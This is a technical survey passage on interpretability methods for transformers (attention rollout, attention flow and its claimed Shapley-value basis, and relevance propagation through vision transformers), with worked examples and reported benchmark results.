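Like raw attention, rollout is class-agnostic because it uses only the attention matrices. Reversing the sign of every weight in the final classifier would turn all the evidence for "dog" into evidence against it, but the map would not change.

*GeoSEAN* (2026) presents a system that identifies the Southeast Asian country where a photograph was taken. A frozen image encoder from CLIP, a model trained on captioned images, feeds a small classifier. Rollout covers only the encoder, so the paper interprets the heatmaps as spatial emphasis within the encoder's representation, not as reasons for choosing one country over another.

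### From sentences to photographs

Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on text, where it agreed with their reference scores better than raw attention did. The method doesn't depend on words, and five months later Dosovitskiy and colleagues used it for the attention pictures in the ViT paper. They averaged the 16 heads of ViT-Large and multiplied the matrices of all its layers. They don't mention the identity matrix in their short description, and leaving it out can change which patch ranks highest, as it does in the three-token example.

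"An Image is Worth 16x16 Words" shows rollout maps for some representative images and a random selection, and concludes that the model attends to regions that are "semantically relevant for classification". The maps make this plausible, but the paper doesn't measure whether removing the bright regions changes the predictions. Rollout also gives the same map for every class, so it can't show which regions support a particular one.

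Rollout doesn't work for every vision transformer. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, used it for a small ViT but not for Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows and progressively merges patches. Swin averages its final patch vectors instead of using a [CLS] token, and its windowed matrices don't define a route between every pair of tokens in the image. Jia and colleagues also note that rollout uses the matrices that route information in the model, although the model never computes their product.

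Rollout also favors early tokens in decoders, which produce text one token at a time. Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so more paths lead to the early ones. With three tokens and two layers, and each token attending equally to every token available to it, rollout gives the last token's row as 0.32, 0.24 and 0.44. The first token gets a higher score than the second, although the last token attends to both equally. Abnar and Zuidema warned of this bias and recommended correcting for the number of tokens each position can attend to.

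*DEX-AR* (2026) uses rollout as a baseline for vision-language models of this kind. For every generated token, the baseline computes a rollout matrix and takes the last token's scores for the image tokens, then sums these scores over the whole answer. The equations normalise each row but don't correct for position. Since the image tokens come first in the sequence, the earliest patches may look more important than they are.

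### Variants of the method

Much rollout software departs from the original method. *Explainability for Vision Transformers*, a code repository catalogued by Ecosyste.ms, adds what it calls "tweaks and tricks" to get rollout working: a choice of ways to combine the heads and the removal of the lowest attention weights. It also adds a gradient version for a chosen class.

*AttentionRollout* in PnPXAI, an open-source library of explanation methods, has similar options. By default it takes the minimum over the heads instead of the mean, so a connection is kept only if every head uses it. In the earlier example, where only one of twelve heads attends to the dog's face, the maximum would keep that head's weight of 0.6, while the minimum would reduce it to zero.

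The library then sets the lowest 90% of the weights in each layer's matrix to zero, apart from the weight of [CLS] on itself. This makes the picture cleaner but also increases the residual connection's share of each row. If the surviving weights in a row add up to 0.2, halving them gives 0.1, against 0.5 from the identity. After renormalisation, the residual connection has 83% of the row instead of half. Changing the cut-off to remove noise therefore also changes how far rollout traces information between tokens.

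Other variants estimate which heads deserve more weight. *GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) computes the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the attention weights. For each head, it either sums the absolute values of the gradients (L1) or takes the square root of the sum of their squares (L2). It scales the results to sum to one and uses them to weight the heads before rollout. Jo, Jang and Park tested the method on a ViT-Large model fine-tuned on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and images of only 64 by 64 pixels.

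| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher) | Insertion (higher) | Deletion (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |

The first two columns compare the model's confidence on the full image with its confidence on the highlighted part alone. They show the average percentage of confidence lost and the percentage of images on which confidence rises. The other two track the class probability as pixels are added or removed in the order the map ranks them. GMAR improves on rollout in all four columns, though Grad-CAM has the best average increase and deletion scores.

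It is less clear that the head weights account for all of GMAR's gains. GMAR's printed algorithm adds the identity after each multiplication, whereas standard rollout adds it before. With the identity at full weight, two layers give W₁W₂ + W₂ + I, which lacks the W₁ term in the usual product (W₁ + I)(W₂ + I). The missing term covers content that attention moves in one layer and the residual connection carries through the other. GMAR is also only weakly class-specific. Gradients enter as one unsigned number per head, so a head that lowers the class score can get as much weight as one that raises it.

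GMAR's algorithm and PnPXAI's code may also multiply the layers in the reverse of the order Abnar and Zuidema specified. Both put each new layer on the right of the product, so if they process the layers from first to last, the [CLS] row starts from attention in the first layer instead of the last.

In *There is More to Attention*, Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari (2025) multiply the first head of every layer together, then the second, and so on, instead of averaging the heads before multiplying. In each resulting matrix, they keep only scores that exceed the mean by a set number of standard deviations, then combine the heads. On photographs of Mexican buildings, the area under the deletion curve was 0.345 for rollout, 0.323 for this method, and 0.282 for a version that multiplies attention by its gradient for a chosen class. The improvement from 0.345 to 0.323 is small compared with the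 spread across images, which was about 0.15 to 0.18.

This construction depends on how the heads are numbered, which is arbitrary. Swapping two heads in one layer, along with their learned weights, leaves every prediction unchanged but changes which heads are multiplied together, so it can change the explanation.

### What repeated multiplication does to differences between tokens

Each row of the rollout matrix is a map for one token, and multiplying more layers tends to make these maps more alike. In the three-token network, the final [CLS] row is a weighted average of the three layer 1 rows, with weights 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05. Averaging can bring rows closer together but can't move them further apart.

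Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, measured this with the Dobrushin coefficient, a standard tool for products of matrices whose rows sum to one:

κ(P) = ½ × the largest value, over all pairs of rows, of the sum of their absolute differences

The coefficient κ is the share of a row's weight that would have to move to turn it into another row, measured for the two rows that differ most. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if some pair of rows has no overlap. In layer 1 of the example, after mixing with the identity, the rows for [CLS] and B differ by 0.6, 0.25 and 0.85, so κ is 0.85.

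For a single layer, Biccari and colleagues show that

κ(0.5W + 0.5I) ≤ ½ (1 + κ(W))

and the coefficient of the whole rollout is at most the product of the coefficients of its layers. They also prove a lower limit for each layer of (n − 2) / (2(n − 1)) with n tokens, which is 0.497 for ViT-Base. One layer can therefore do little more than halve the differences, because half of each matrix is the identity.

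In the example, κ(W) is 0.7 and the bound gives exactly 0.85. *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026) examines how often the bound holds with equality in trained transformers. Where it does, the estimates for individual layers can't be improved, but their product may still overstate the differences left in the full rollout.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the maps converge, because differences can persist if κ(W) gets close enough to 1 in layer after layer. To check whether the maps converge in practice, Biccari and colleagues trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers to predict a person's age from 72 metabolic and clinical measurements, with one token per measurement. Averaged over the test set, the rollout matrix had a coefficient of 0.17 with three layers, 0.00076 with eleven and 0.0000015 with twenty. Accuracy hardly changed with depth.

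Each extra layer roughly halved the coefficient, about as expected if all tokens in a layer had the same attention weights. A ViT may behave differently because some heads in its lowest layers attend only to nearby patches. Averaging over many inputs can also lower the coefficient, so these numbers may understate how much the maps for a single person differed.

If a ViT does reach this state, its [CLS] map is almost the same as the map for any patch, even a patch of empty background. The upper layers also have little influence on the map, because any weighted average of the nearly equal rows from the lower layers gives nearly the same row. This would be a serious fault in an explanation, because the last layers finish computing the vector that the model classifies.

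Identical rows can still form an uneven map, since κ is zero whether all tokens trace back evenly to the whole image or all trace back to one patch. In the age models, training made the common row less even. Its summed absolute difference from a uniform row was about 0.15, compared with 0.018 for models with random weights. Biccari and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that the highlighted variables matter, and they use rollout to study how attention passes between tokens rather than to explain predictions. Across all 72 variables, rollout's ranking had almost no correlation with that of an attribution method that uses gradients of the prediction, although the two shared between two and five of their top six variables in individual runs.

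Leaving out the identity matrix removes the limit on how fast the rows converge. *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* (2026) compares products of random matrices with products of attention matrices from a trained transformer, and finds that the rows converge faster in the trained products. Its explanation is that the layers are not independent: as the tokens become more alike, so do the attention rows computed from them.

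*Attention (as Discrete-Time Markov) Chains* (2025) uses the same convergence to rank tokens, much as PageRank ranks web pages by their links. It treats a single attention matrix as a Markov chain, a random walk in which the weights are the probabilities of moving from one token to another. After many steps, the probability of being at a given token no longer depends on where the walk started, and the paper ranks tokens by these long-run probabilities. Independence from the starting token is an advantage for this ranking, but an explanation of ViT's prediction has to start from [CLS].

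## Attention flow and the first comparison with raw attention

Abnar and Zuidema's second method, attention flow, starts from the same matrices as rollout, with the heads averaged and each layer's averaged matrix mixed equally with the identity matrix. Rollout treats a weight of 0.4 as the share of a token's content that came from another token, whereas attention flow treats it as an upper limit on that share.

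### Attention as a flow network

A flow network is a directed graph in which every edge has a capacity, the most it can carry, like a system of pipes. One node is the source and another is the sink. A flow assigns an amount to each edge so that no edge carries more than its capacity and, at every node except the source and the sink, the amount coming in equals the amount going out (conservation of flow). The maximum flow is the largest total that can travel from source to sink.

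In attention flow, the nodes are the tokens at every layer, including the input. Edges run from each token to the tokens one layer below, with the mixed attention weights as capacities. For ViT, the source is the [CLS] token after the last layer. Each patch is the sink in turn, and its score is the maximum flow to it, so a full map requires solving 196 maximum-flow problems.

In attention flow, a single path can carry no more than the weight of its lowest-weight edge, because whatever enters a node has to leave it. A path with weights 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 therefore counts as 0.2, whereas rollout multiplies the weights and gets 0.162. The gap grows with depth. Twelve edges of 0.5 in a row count as 0.5 in attention flow but about 0.0002 in rollout.

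In the three-token network used to illustrate rollout, [CLS] has edges of capacity 0.55, 0.4 and 0.05 to the [CLS], A and B tokens one layer down. No two paths to the same input token share an edge, so the maximum flow is the sum of the narrowest edges:

A = min(0.55, 0.3) + min(0.4, 0.6) + min(0.05, 0.05) = 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.75

B = min(0.55, 0.1) + min(0.4, 0.4) + min(0.05, 0.95) = 0.1 + 0.4 + 0.05 = 0.55

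[CLS] = min(0.55, 0.6) = 0.55

These scores add up to 1.85 because each comes from a separate problem in which the whole network is available, so unlike rollout's scores, they are not shares of a total. Flow also separates the patches less sharply than rollout or the raw map of layer 2. A's score is 8 times B's in the raw map, 1.55 times in rollout and 1.36 times in flow.

With more layers, paths can share edges, and adding up their narrowest edges then overestimates the flow. Suppose we add a third layer on top, with an edge of capacity 0.6 from the new [CLS] token to the old one. The three paths to A that pass through the old token all use this edge. Their narrowest edges still add up to 0.75, but the shared edge can carry only 0.6. The flow to B by the same route stays at 0.55, so A's lead shrinks from 0.2 to 0.05.

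In a network of any depth, an input token's score has two upper limits. It can't exceed 1, because the capacities leaving the top [CLS] token sum to one. It also can't exceed the total capacity of the edges that reach the input token, which is 0.5 from its own residual connection plus half the attention it receives in layer 1. If the layers in between provide enough routes, the score equals the lower of these limits, and every token that receives at least average attention in layer 1 scores exactly 1. That may be why Abnar and Zuidema found no sharp distinctions among the most attended tokens in their flow maps. They regard this lack of sharp distinctions as useful for finding a set of important tokens.

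### Why vision papers left it out

Abnar and Zuidema give the computational complexity of rollout as O(dn²) and of flow as O(d²n⁴), where d is the number of layers and n is the number of tokens. Ignoring constant factors, these come to about 470,000 and 2 × 10¹¹ for ViT-Base, which has 12 layers and 197 tokens. Halving the patch side length would quadruple the number of patches and multiply the figure for flow by roughly 250.

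Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments, saying it was much slower than rollout. Two years later, *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) left it out for the same reason when comparing explanation methods on ViT-Base. Text of similar length had already been a problem in *Order in the Court* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2021), which could not compute flow for film reviews with a six-layer model, even after removing reviews longer than 240 tokens.

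Attention flow is practical to compute on short inputs. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) reports that a ten-word sentence took 0.15 seconds with rollout and 2.3 seconds with its version of flow. The paper also lists newer maximum-flow algorithms whose running time grows almost in proportion to the number of edges, which is about 470,000 for ViT-Base, but it still names running time on long inputs as its method's main limitation. Most of the evidence about attention flow therefore comes from text.

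### The subject-verb experiments

Abnar and Zuidema chose a task in which it is fairly clear which word should matter. The model reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key", while "cabinets" is an attractor, a noun of the opposite number that could mislead the model. They trained a transformer with 6 layers, 8 heads and vectors of length 128. Every token could attend to every other, and a classifier made the prediction from the final [CLS] vector. The model's accuracy was 96%.

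On 2,000 test sentences, they computed the rank correlation between the [CLS] row of each kind of map and their two reference scores: blank-out, which replaces one word at a time with a placeholder, and the gradient with respect to the input. They repeated the comparison for each layer, tracing back from [CLS] at that layer to the input:

| Reference | Method | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
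| Blank-out | Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Blank-out | Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Blank-out | Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | Raw attention | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Gradient | Rollout | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Gradient | Flow | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

At the last layer, attention flow and rollout both clearly beat raw attention. They correlate equally well with blank-out scores, but flow's correlation with gradients is 0.07 higher. The correlations vary widely between sentences, with a spread of 0.22 to 0.39 around the last-layer averages. Averaging over 2,000 sentences gives a much more stable figure, so flow's lead on gradients is probably real for this model, but the comparison covers only one trained model.

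However, the layer 1 column shows that raw attention, before the tokens have mixed, matches blank-out almost as well on this task as rollout or flow does after six layers.

Rollout and flow also start oddly low. In layer 1, they differ from raw attention only by the added identity matrix, which raises [CLS]'s score for itself and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The fall from 0.69 to 0.32 must therefore come from the rank of [CLS] alone. One token can have that much effect in a short sentence. Moving one token from the bottom to the top of an otherwise perfect ranking of 15 lowers the correlation by 0.375. Heatmaps for ViT leave out the [CLS] score, so this part of the comparison doesn't apply to images.

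In one example, the model correctly classified a sentence about an article on large systems. Rollout and flow both gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to the attractor, "systems", but neither map indicates that "article" supports the right answer and "systems" counts against it.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, found the same weakness with this kind of sentence in a pretrained six-layer BERT. They multiplied gradients along paths through the network, which gave the subject a positive influence on the correct verb form and the attractor a negative one. Paths selected by attention weights didn't separate the two. Across all their tasks, residual connections made up 75.4% of the steps on the influential paths, well above the 50% that rollout and flow assume.

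Rollout and flow lost almost all of their advantage over raw attention on a more realistic model. Abnar and Zuidema compared last-layer maps with gradients on 100 samples, using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow, each with a spread of about 0.2. With so few samples, these differences could be due to chance, and all three methods correlated only weakly with the gradients.

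"Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers" also examines how BERT fills in a missing "his" or "her" in two sentences, each with two possible referents. Attention rollout and attention flow were both consistent with BERT's choice in one sentence, but only attention flow was in the other. Two sentences are too few to rank the methods.

### What agreement with gradients can establish

A method whose scores correlate highly with gradients ranks the words much as gradients do, but this is evidence of a correct ranking only if the gradient ranking is correct. Chefer and colleagues noted that both reference scores came from the network under study rather than from an independent benchmark, and that raw attention was the only baseline.

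Neely and colleagues named the paper as an example of "agreement as evaluation", the practice of grading an explanation method by its correlation with established ones. They tested the practice by comparing five established methods with each other. On DistilBERT, the average Kendall's τ between these methods was only 0.11. Attention rollout agreed with them slightly more, at 0.17. If the reference methods disagree with each other, a new method's correlation with one of them, high or low, is weak evidence of its quality.

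*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) extends this argument by pointing out that two similar explanations can have poorly correlated rankings, and that nobody has shown that a single ideal explanation exists. If a sentence has two or three words that matter and a dozen that don't, the order of the dozen is close to arbitrary but largely determines the correlation.

Blank-out is the better of the two references because it measures a real change in the model's output. However, if either of two words is enough for the prediction, removing one changes nothing, so both score zero. This is less of a problem when one noun determines the verb than in a film review with several words of praise. The blank-out result is therefore reasonable evidence that rollout and flow identify the words this small model used. The DistilBERT result relies on gradients alone, so it doesn't show whether they also identify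 the words a larger model uses.

### The argument that flows are Shapley values

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offered a theoretical reason to prefer flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players who earned it together. A payoff function v gives the amount that each possible group of players would earn. If the players join one at a time, each adds some amount to the payoff, and a player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all orders of joining:

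φ(i) = average over all orders of [v(players before i, together with i) − v(players before i)]

Shapley values add up to the full payoff. Players who contribute equally to every group get equal values (symmetry), a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the values for the sum of two games are the sums of the values for each game. No other way of dividing the payoff has all these properties, which makes Shapley values appealing as explanations when the players are input tokens.

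The proof for attention flow has five steps:

1. Take the tokens of a single layer as the players.
2. Run a maximum-flow algorithm once on the complete network and keep the flow it finds.
3. Define the payoff of a group as the amount of this flow that passes through its members.
4. Tokens in the same layer have no edges between them, so removing one lowers the payoff by exactly its own outflow, whichever other tokens are in the group.
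5. The average of a constant is that constant, so each token's Shapley value is its outflow.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also argue that neither raw attention weights nor rollout values can be Shapley values for any game, except when all tokens receive equal attention. They recommend using attention flow alongside more traditional explanations where possible.

Steps 2 and 3 make the result much weaker than it sounds. Once the flow is fixed, a group's payoff is the sum of its members' scores, and any list of numbers is a set of Shapley values for a game of that kind. Raw attention would also qualify if one held the weights fixed and defined the payoff as their sum. The proof that raw attention can't qualify assumes that a removed token's attention is redistributed to the remaining tokens, but the proof for flow doesn't make that assumption.

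The payoff also isn't what most users want explained. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that it doesn't reflect whether the prediction is correct, but they think it reflects the model's confidence. Even that is doubtful, because scaling up the final classifier's weights would make the model more confident without changing the flow.

### Objections to the proof

Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, reject step 4. Suppose two tokens in one layer each have an edge of capacity 0.5 to a third token, which can pass on only 0.5 in total. Either token alone can deliver 0.5, and both together can deliver no more. If the flow is recomputed for each group, a token's contribution does depend on which tokens are already in the group. It adds 0.5 when it joins first and nothing when it joins second, so each token's Shapley value is 0.25. But a single run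 of a maximum-flow algorithm may send the whole 0.5 through one token. Identical tokens would then score 0.5 and 0, which violates symmetry.

Metzger and colleagues' own version computes a separate maximum flow for each token, as Abnar and Zuidema did, and defines a group's payoff as the sum of its tokens' flows. The scores are then Shapley values by construction, a correspondence that Metzger and colleagues call trivial. In the example, each token scores 0.5 and the pair's payoff is 1, although only 0.5 can pass through at once.

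Azarkhalili and Libbrecht argue that the symmetry problem arises because a network can have many maximum flows. They built each network twice, with the edges reversed the second time, and ran the algorithm on both. The total flow was always the same, but individual token scores differed for every sentence they tried. A Shapley value has to be unique, so they conclude that the 2021 scores are not well defined. Abnar and Zuidema's original scores don't have this problem, because each is the total of a separate maximum flow, and that total is unique.

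To get a single answer, they add a penalty to the maximum-flow problem. With flow f and capacity u on each edge, and a small positive constant μ, the penalty is

−μ × sum over edges of [log(f) + log(u − f)]

The penalty grows without limit as an edge gets close to empty or full, so the solution spreads the flow out, and there is only one best solution. In the two-token example, each token would get about 0.25. Having a unique solution makes the scores reproducible and restores the argument of the 2021 proof. But the payoff is still the sum of the scores, so the weakness in steps 2 and 3 remains.

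Covert and colleagues object that flow treats each token's influence as additive and so can't represent interactions, such as two patches that matter only in combination. The widely used SHAP methods instead define the payoff as the model's output when some of the input is missing. If flow and SHAP explained the same thing, their rankings should be similar. Neely and colleagues compared flow with two SHAP approximations on four text datasets and found a Kendall's τ between 0.02 and 0.23. The approximations also disagreed with each other, so flow isn't the only reason for the low figures, but the results don't support treating flow as a substitute for SHAP.

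### Masking tests

Perturbation tests are more direct. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht ran one with BERT models on five datasets, masking the 10% to 90% of tokens that each map ranked highest. The figures are the average drop in the predicted class's probability, so higher is better:

| Dataset | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow | Flow, attention × gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 0.348 | 0.322 | 0.371 | 0.427 |
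| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.329 | 0.354 | 0.313 | 0.498 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.383 | 0.260 | 0.398 | 0.429 |
| Amazon (product reviews) | 0.353 | 0.304 | 0.388 | 0.439 |
| AG News (topics) | 0.301 | 0.249 | 0.352 | 0.398 |

Flow beats both raw attention and rollout on every dataset except IMDB. Rollout does worse than raw attention on four of the five datasets, which contradicts the ranking from the subject-verb task. This version of flow includes the penalty and uses plain attention weights, without the identity matrix, as capacities, so it differs slightly from the 2020 method.

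The capacities in the last column are computed by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight, setting negative products to zero and averaging over the heads. This raises flow's score on every dataset, by 0.031 to 0.185. The gradient also makes the map class-specific, unlike the map from plain flow.

### Extension to decoders

*Revisiting Negation in Neural Machine Translation* (2021) was an early application of attention flow beyond encoders, tracing it from a translation model's decoder back to the source words. Metzger and colleagues gave a general construction. For a model with an encoder and a decoder, they connect the encoder's final tokens to every decoder layer, use the co-attention weights as capacities, and compute the maximum flow from an input token to the position that predicts the next word.

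In a decoder, flow favours early tokens, as rollout does, because those tokens have more routes to the output. In a decoder with at least two layers, if every edge had capacity c, token m could send a flow of (n − m + 1) × c to position n. Metzger and colleagues therefore rescale each score by a factor based on the two positions, so that equal capacities give equal scores. In GPT-2, the first token still had the largest flow whatever the input was, so the number of routes can't be the only cause.

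One of their experiments comes close to having a known answer. They trained a transformer to find values that make a logical formula true. They then gave it "b or (a and not a)", where the part in brackets is always false, so only b matters. The tokens for a received much less flow than the token for b, whichever side of the formula they were on.

Another experiment shows that flow can miss the token that changed the prediction. A sentiment model rated "John is a good killer." as negative with a probability of 0.89. Adding a smiling emoji at the end lowered that probability to 0.10 and made positive the most likely class, at 0.59, but "killer" still received the most flow of any ordinary token. When Metzger and colleagues computed the flow for each head separately, they found that some heads sent all of it to the emoji, which averaging the heads had hidden.

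## Relevance propagation through a vision transformer

Attention rollout and attention flow use only the attention weights, so neither can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Transformer attribution, Chefer and colleagues' first method, starts from the score of one class and works backward through every layer of the network. It adapts layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method developed for older image classifiers.

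### Sharing one neuron's relevance

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, define LRP by a requirement, not by a formula. The relevance of all the neurons in a layer has to add up to the same total in every layer, from the classifier's output down to the pixels. This requirement is conservation. The output neuron starts with relevance equal to its own score, and each neuron then divides its relevance among the neurons that feed into it. The basic rule divides it in proportion to their contributions:

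share of input i in neuron j = R(j) × x(i)w(i,j) / sum over k of x(k)w(k,j)

Here R(j) is the relevance of neuron j, x(i) is the value of input i, and w(i,j) is the weight between them.

Suppose a neuron has relevance 3 and three inputs with values 2, 1 and 1 and weights 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The inputs contribute 1, 1 and −0.5 to its sum, which is 1.5. Their proportional shares of the relevance are 2, 2 and −1, which add up to 3. The third share is negative because that input reduced the sum. If an input feeds several neurons, its relevance is the total of its shares from all of them. Relevance passes unchanged through the activation function that follows the sum.

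A bias makes conservation approximate. With a bias of 0.5, the sum in the example would be 2 and the shares would be 1.5, 1.5 and −0.75. These add up to 2.25, and the remaining 0.75 goes to the bias.

The rule also becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. If the third weight were −1.99, the sum would be 0.01 and the shares would be 300, 300 and −597. Bach and colleagues suggest two remedies. The first adds a small constant to the denominator, which limits the shares but loses some of the relevance. With a constant of 0.1, the shares are about 27, 27 and −54, and they add up to 0.27 instead of 3. The second divides the relevance separately among positive and negative contributions, with weights α and β that add up to one. With α = 1 and β = 0, negative contributions get no relevance, and the shares are 1.5, 1.5 and 0 whether the third weight is −0.5 or −1.99.

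Negative shares can be useful, though. Bach and colleagues applied the basic rule to a network that recognises handwritten digits. For an image of a 2, the map for the class "6" was positive on the lower part of the digit and negative on the upper arc, which a 6 doesn't have. A rule that discards negative contributions loses this contrast between classes.

### The argument from Taylor expansion

Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition*, considered these rules mainly heuristic and looked for a theoretical basis. They treat a neuron's relevance as a function of its inputs and choose a root, a set of input values at which the relevance is zero. A Taylor expansion then approximates the relevance by its slope at the root, and each input's term in that approximation is its share:

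share of input i = (∂R(j)/∂x(i) at the root) × (x(i) − root(i))

Different roots lead to different sharing rules. For a ReLU neuron whose inputs are never negative, Montavon and colleagues reduce all the inputs with positive weights by the same proportion until the neuron's output reaches zero. In the example, a 75% reduction lowers the first two contributions from 1 to 0.25 each, so the output is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 0. The neuron's relevance of 3 is twice its original output of 1.5, so each input's share is twice the drop in its contribution. The first two contributions each fall by 0.75 and the third is unchanged, which gives shares of 1.5, 1.5 and 0, the same as with α = 1 and β = 0. Montavon and colleagues call this the z⁺-rule.

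They proved that the z⁺-rule conserves relevance and never produces a negative share in a network with one layer of ReLU neurons and no positive biases. For deeper networks, they assumed that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a factor that stays constant when the activations change a little. They gave reasons for this assumption but did not prove it.

A heatmap can satisfy conservation and positivity without being good, as Montavon and colleagues acknowledge. Both properties hold for a map that spreads the score evenly over all pixels and for one that assigns it all to the first pixel. Requiring every share to be positive also assumes that the image contains no evidence against the class.

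### Relevance of attention heads in translation

Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, used LRP to find out which attention heads matter in a translation model whose encoder has six layers of eight heads each. They started from the score of the most probable next word, passed it back to a given encoder layer, and added up the relevance of the neurons in each head. They normalised these totals within the layer and averaged them over a set of sentences.

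In every layer, a few heads had far more relevance than the others. Most of these heads concentrated their attention on a single word, but the most relevant head in the first layer did not. It favoured rare words. In a model trained on film subtitles, it pointed to the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most common.

In a separate experiment, Voita and colleagues gave each head a gate that training could close, and penalised the model for every open gate. They removed 38 of the 48 encoder heads and lost only 0.15 BLEU, a standard translation score. The heads with recognisable functions were generally the last to be removed. The pruning did not use the LRP scores, so it partly confirms them. It does not fully confirm them because the encoder kept training during pruning, and some functions moved to the surviving heads. Still, the result is evidence against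 rollout's practice of giving all heads equal weight.

Voita and colleagues needed scores only for heads, so they stopped at the encoder layer, before reaching the input words. *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) extended LRP to individual tokens two months before Chefer and colleagues posted their paper. It uses conservation to measure the proportions of a prediction that come from the source sentence and from the words already translated. Models trained on more data relied more on the source sentence.

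### Obstacles in a transformer

Chefer and colleagues wanted to propagate relevance through every layer of ViT and BERT. They start with a relevance of 1 for the class they want to explain and 0 for all the others, so the total is 1 no matter how confident the model is. Their general rule for a layer L is

R(x(j)) = sum over i of x(j) × ∂L(i)/∂x(j) × R(i) / L(i)

where L(i) is the layer's i-th output and R(i) is its relevance. For a linear layer, the derivative is the weight, and the formula becomes the basic LRP rule. Transformers cause trouble for it in three places.

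**Negative values.** The z⁺-rule assumes inputs that are never negative, as after a ReLU. GELU turns −1 into about −0.16, and LayerNorm also produces many negative values. An input of −2 with a weight of −0.5 raises a neuron's sum by 1, but the z⁺-rule gives it no share because its weight is negative. Chefer and colleagues therefore look at the sign of the product x(j)w(j,i) instead of the signs of its factors:

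R(x(j)) = sum over i of R(i) × x(j)w(j,i) / sum over k of x(k)w(k,i)

Both sums include only the pairs whose product is zero or positive, so terms in the denominator can't cancel. The Taylor argument also leads to this rule for a ReLU neuron without a positive bias, if one scales down every input that raises the sum. GELU curves near zero, so the argument is only approximate there. Like the z⁺-rule, the new rule discards every contribution that lowered the neuron's sum.

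**Residual connections.** A residual connection adds two vectors, u and v, and the general rule splits the relevance R of their sum into shares of R × u/(u + v) and R × v/(u + v). Chefer and colleagues prove that these shares conserve relevance, but the shares can become enormous. If u is 148.4 and v is −147.4, their sum is 1, so a relevance of 1 splits into shares of 148.4 and −147.4. Over many layers, such large numbers make the computation unstable.

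The remedy is to rescale the shares. Let U be the total of all the shares in u, V the total in v, and T the total relevance that reached the addition. Then

new share of u(j) = R(u(j)) × |U| / (|U| + |V|) × T / U

and the formula for v is the same with U and V exchanged. In the example, the new shares are 148.4 / 295.8 ≈ 0.502 and 147.4 / 295.8 ≈ 0.498. Chefer and colleagues prove that the new totals for u and v always add up to T and that each lies between 0 and T.

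This makes the numbers manageable but changes their meaning. Rescaling changed the share of v from −147.4, which marked v as working against the output, to +0.498, which is almost as much support as u provides. Whenever V is negative and T is positive, the factor T/V reverses the sign of every share in v. For instance, if U is 3 and v has shares of −3 and 1, rescaling turns them into 0.6 and −0.2.

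The proof also limits only the totals, so individual shares can still be large. Suppose u has two entries, 148.4 and −147.4, v has the same two in the opposite order, and each of the two outputs has a relevance of 1. Then U and V are both 1 and T is 2, so rescaling leaves all four shares unchanged, including the two of −147.4. Chefer and colleagues don't report how often sign reversals or large individual shares occur in a trained network.

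**Products of two activations.** A linear layer multiplies its input by fixed weights, and all the relevance goes to the input. In attention, the matrix A multiplies the values V, and both depend on the image. For a single product a × v with relevance R, the general rule assigns a × v × R / (a × v) = R to each factor, so the total doubles. Chefer and colleagues prove that this happens for any matrix product and apply the same rescaling as for residual connections.

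Since the two factors start with equal totals, rescaling always gives half of the relevance to the attention matrices and half to the values, even if attention is spread evenly over all patches and the prediction depends entirely on the values. This equal split is a convention, much like the equal weight that rollout gives to the residual connection. There may be no better choice, because nothing in 2 × 3 = 6 determines how much of the 6 is due to the 2.

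The paper has no separate rule for LayerNorm or for softmax. Later variants of LRP, such as *AttnLRP* (2024), revised the treatment of attention.

### From relevance to a heatmap

Chefer and colleagues don't display the relevance that reaches the pixels. They stop at the attention matrices, combine the relevance there with gradients, and then join the layers as rollout does:

1. Choose a class. Compute the gradient of its score with respect to every attention weight, and propagate its relevance back to the same weights.
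2. In each head, multiply gradient and relevance entry by entry.
3. Set negative products to zero and average the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix.
5. Multiply the matrices of all layers, with the last layer on the left.
6. Take the [CLS] row without its first entry, and arrange the patch scores in a grid.

As a formula, the matrix for one layer is

Ā = I + average over heads of (∇A ⊙ R)⁺

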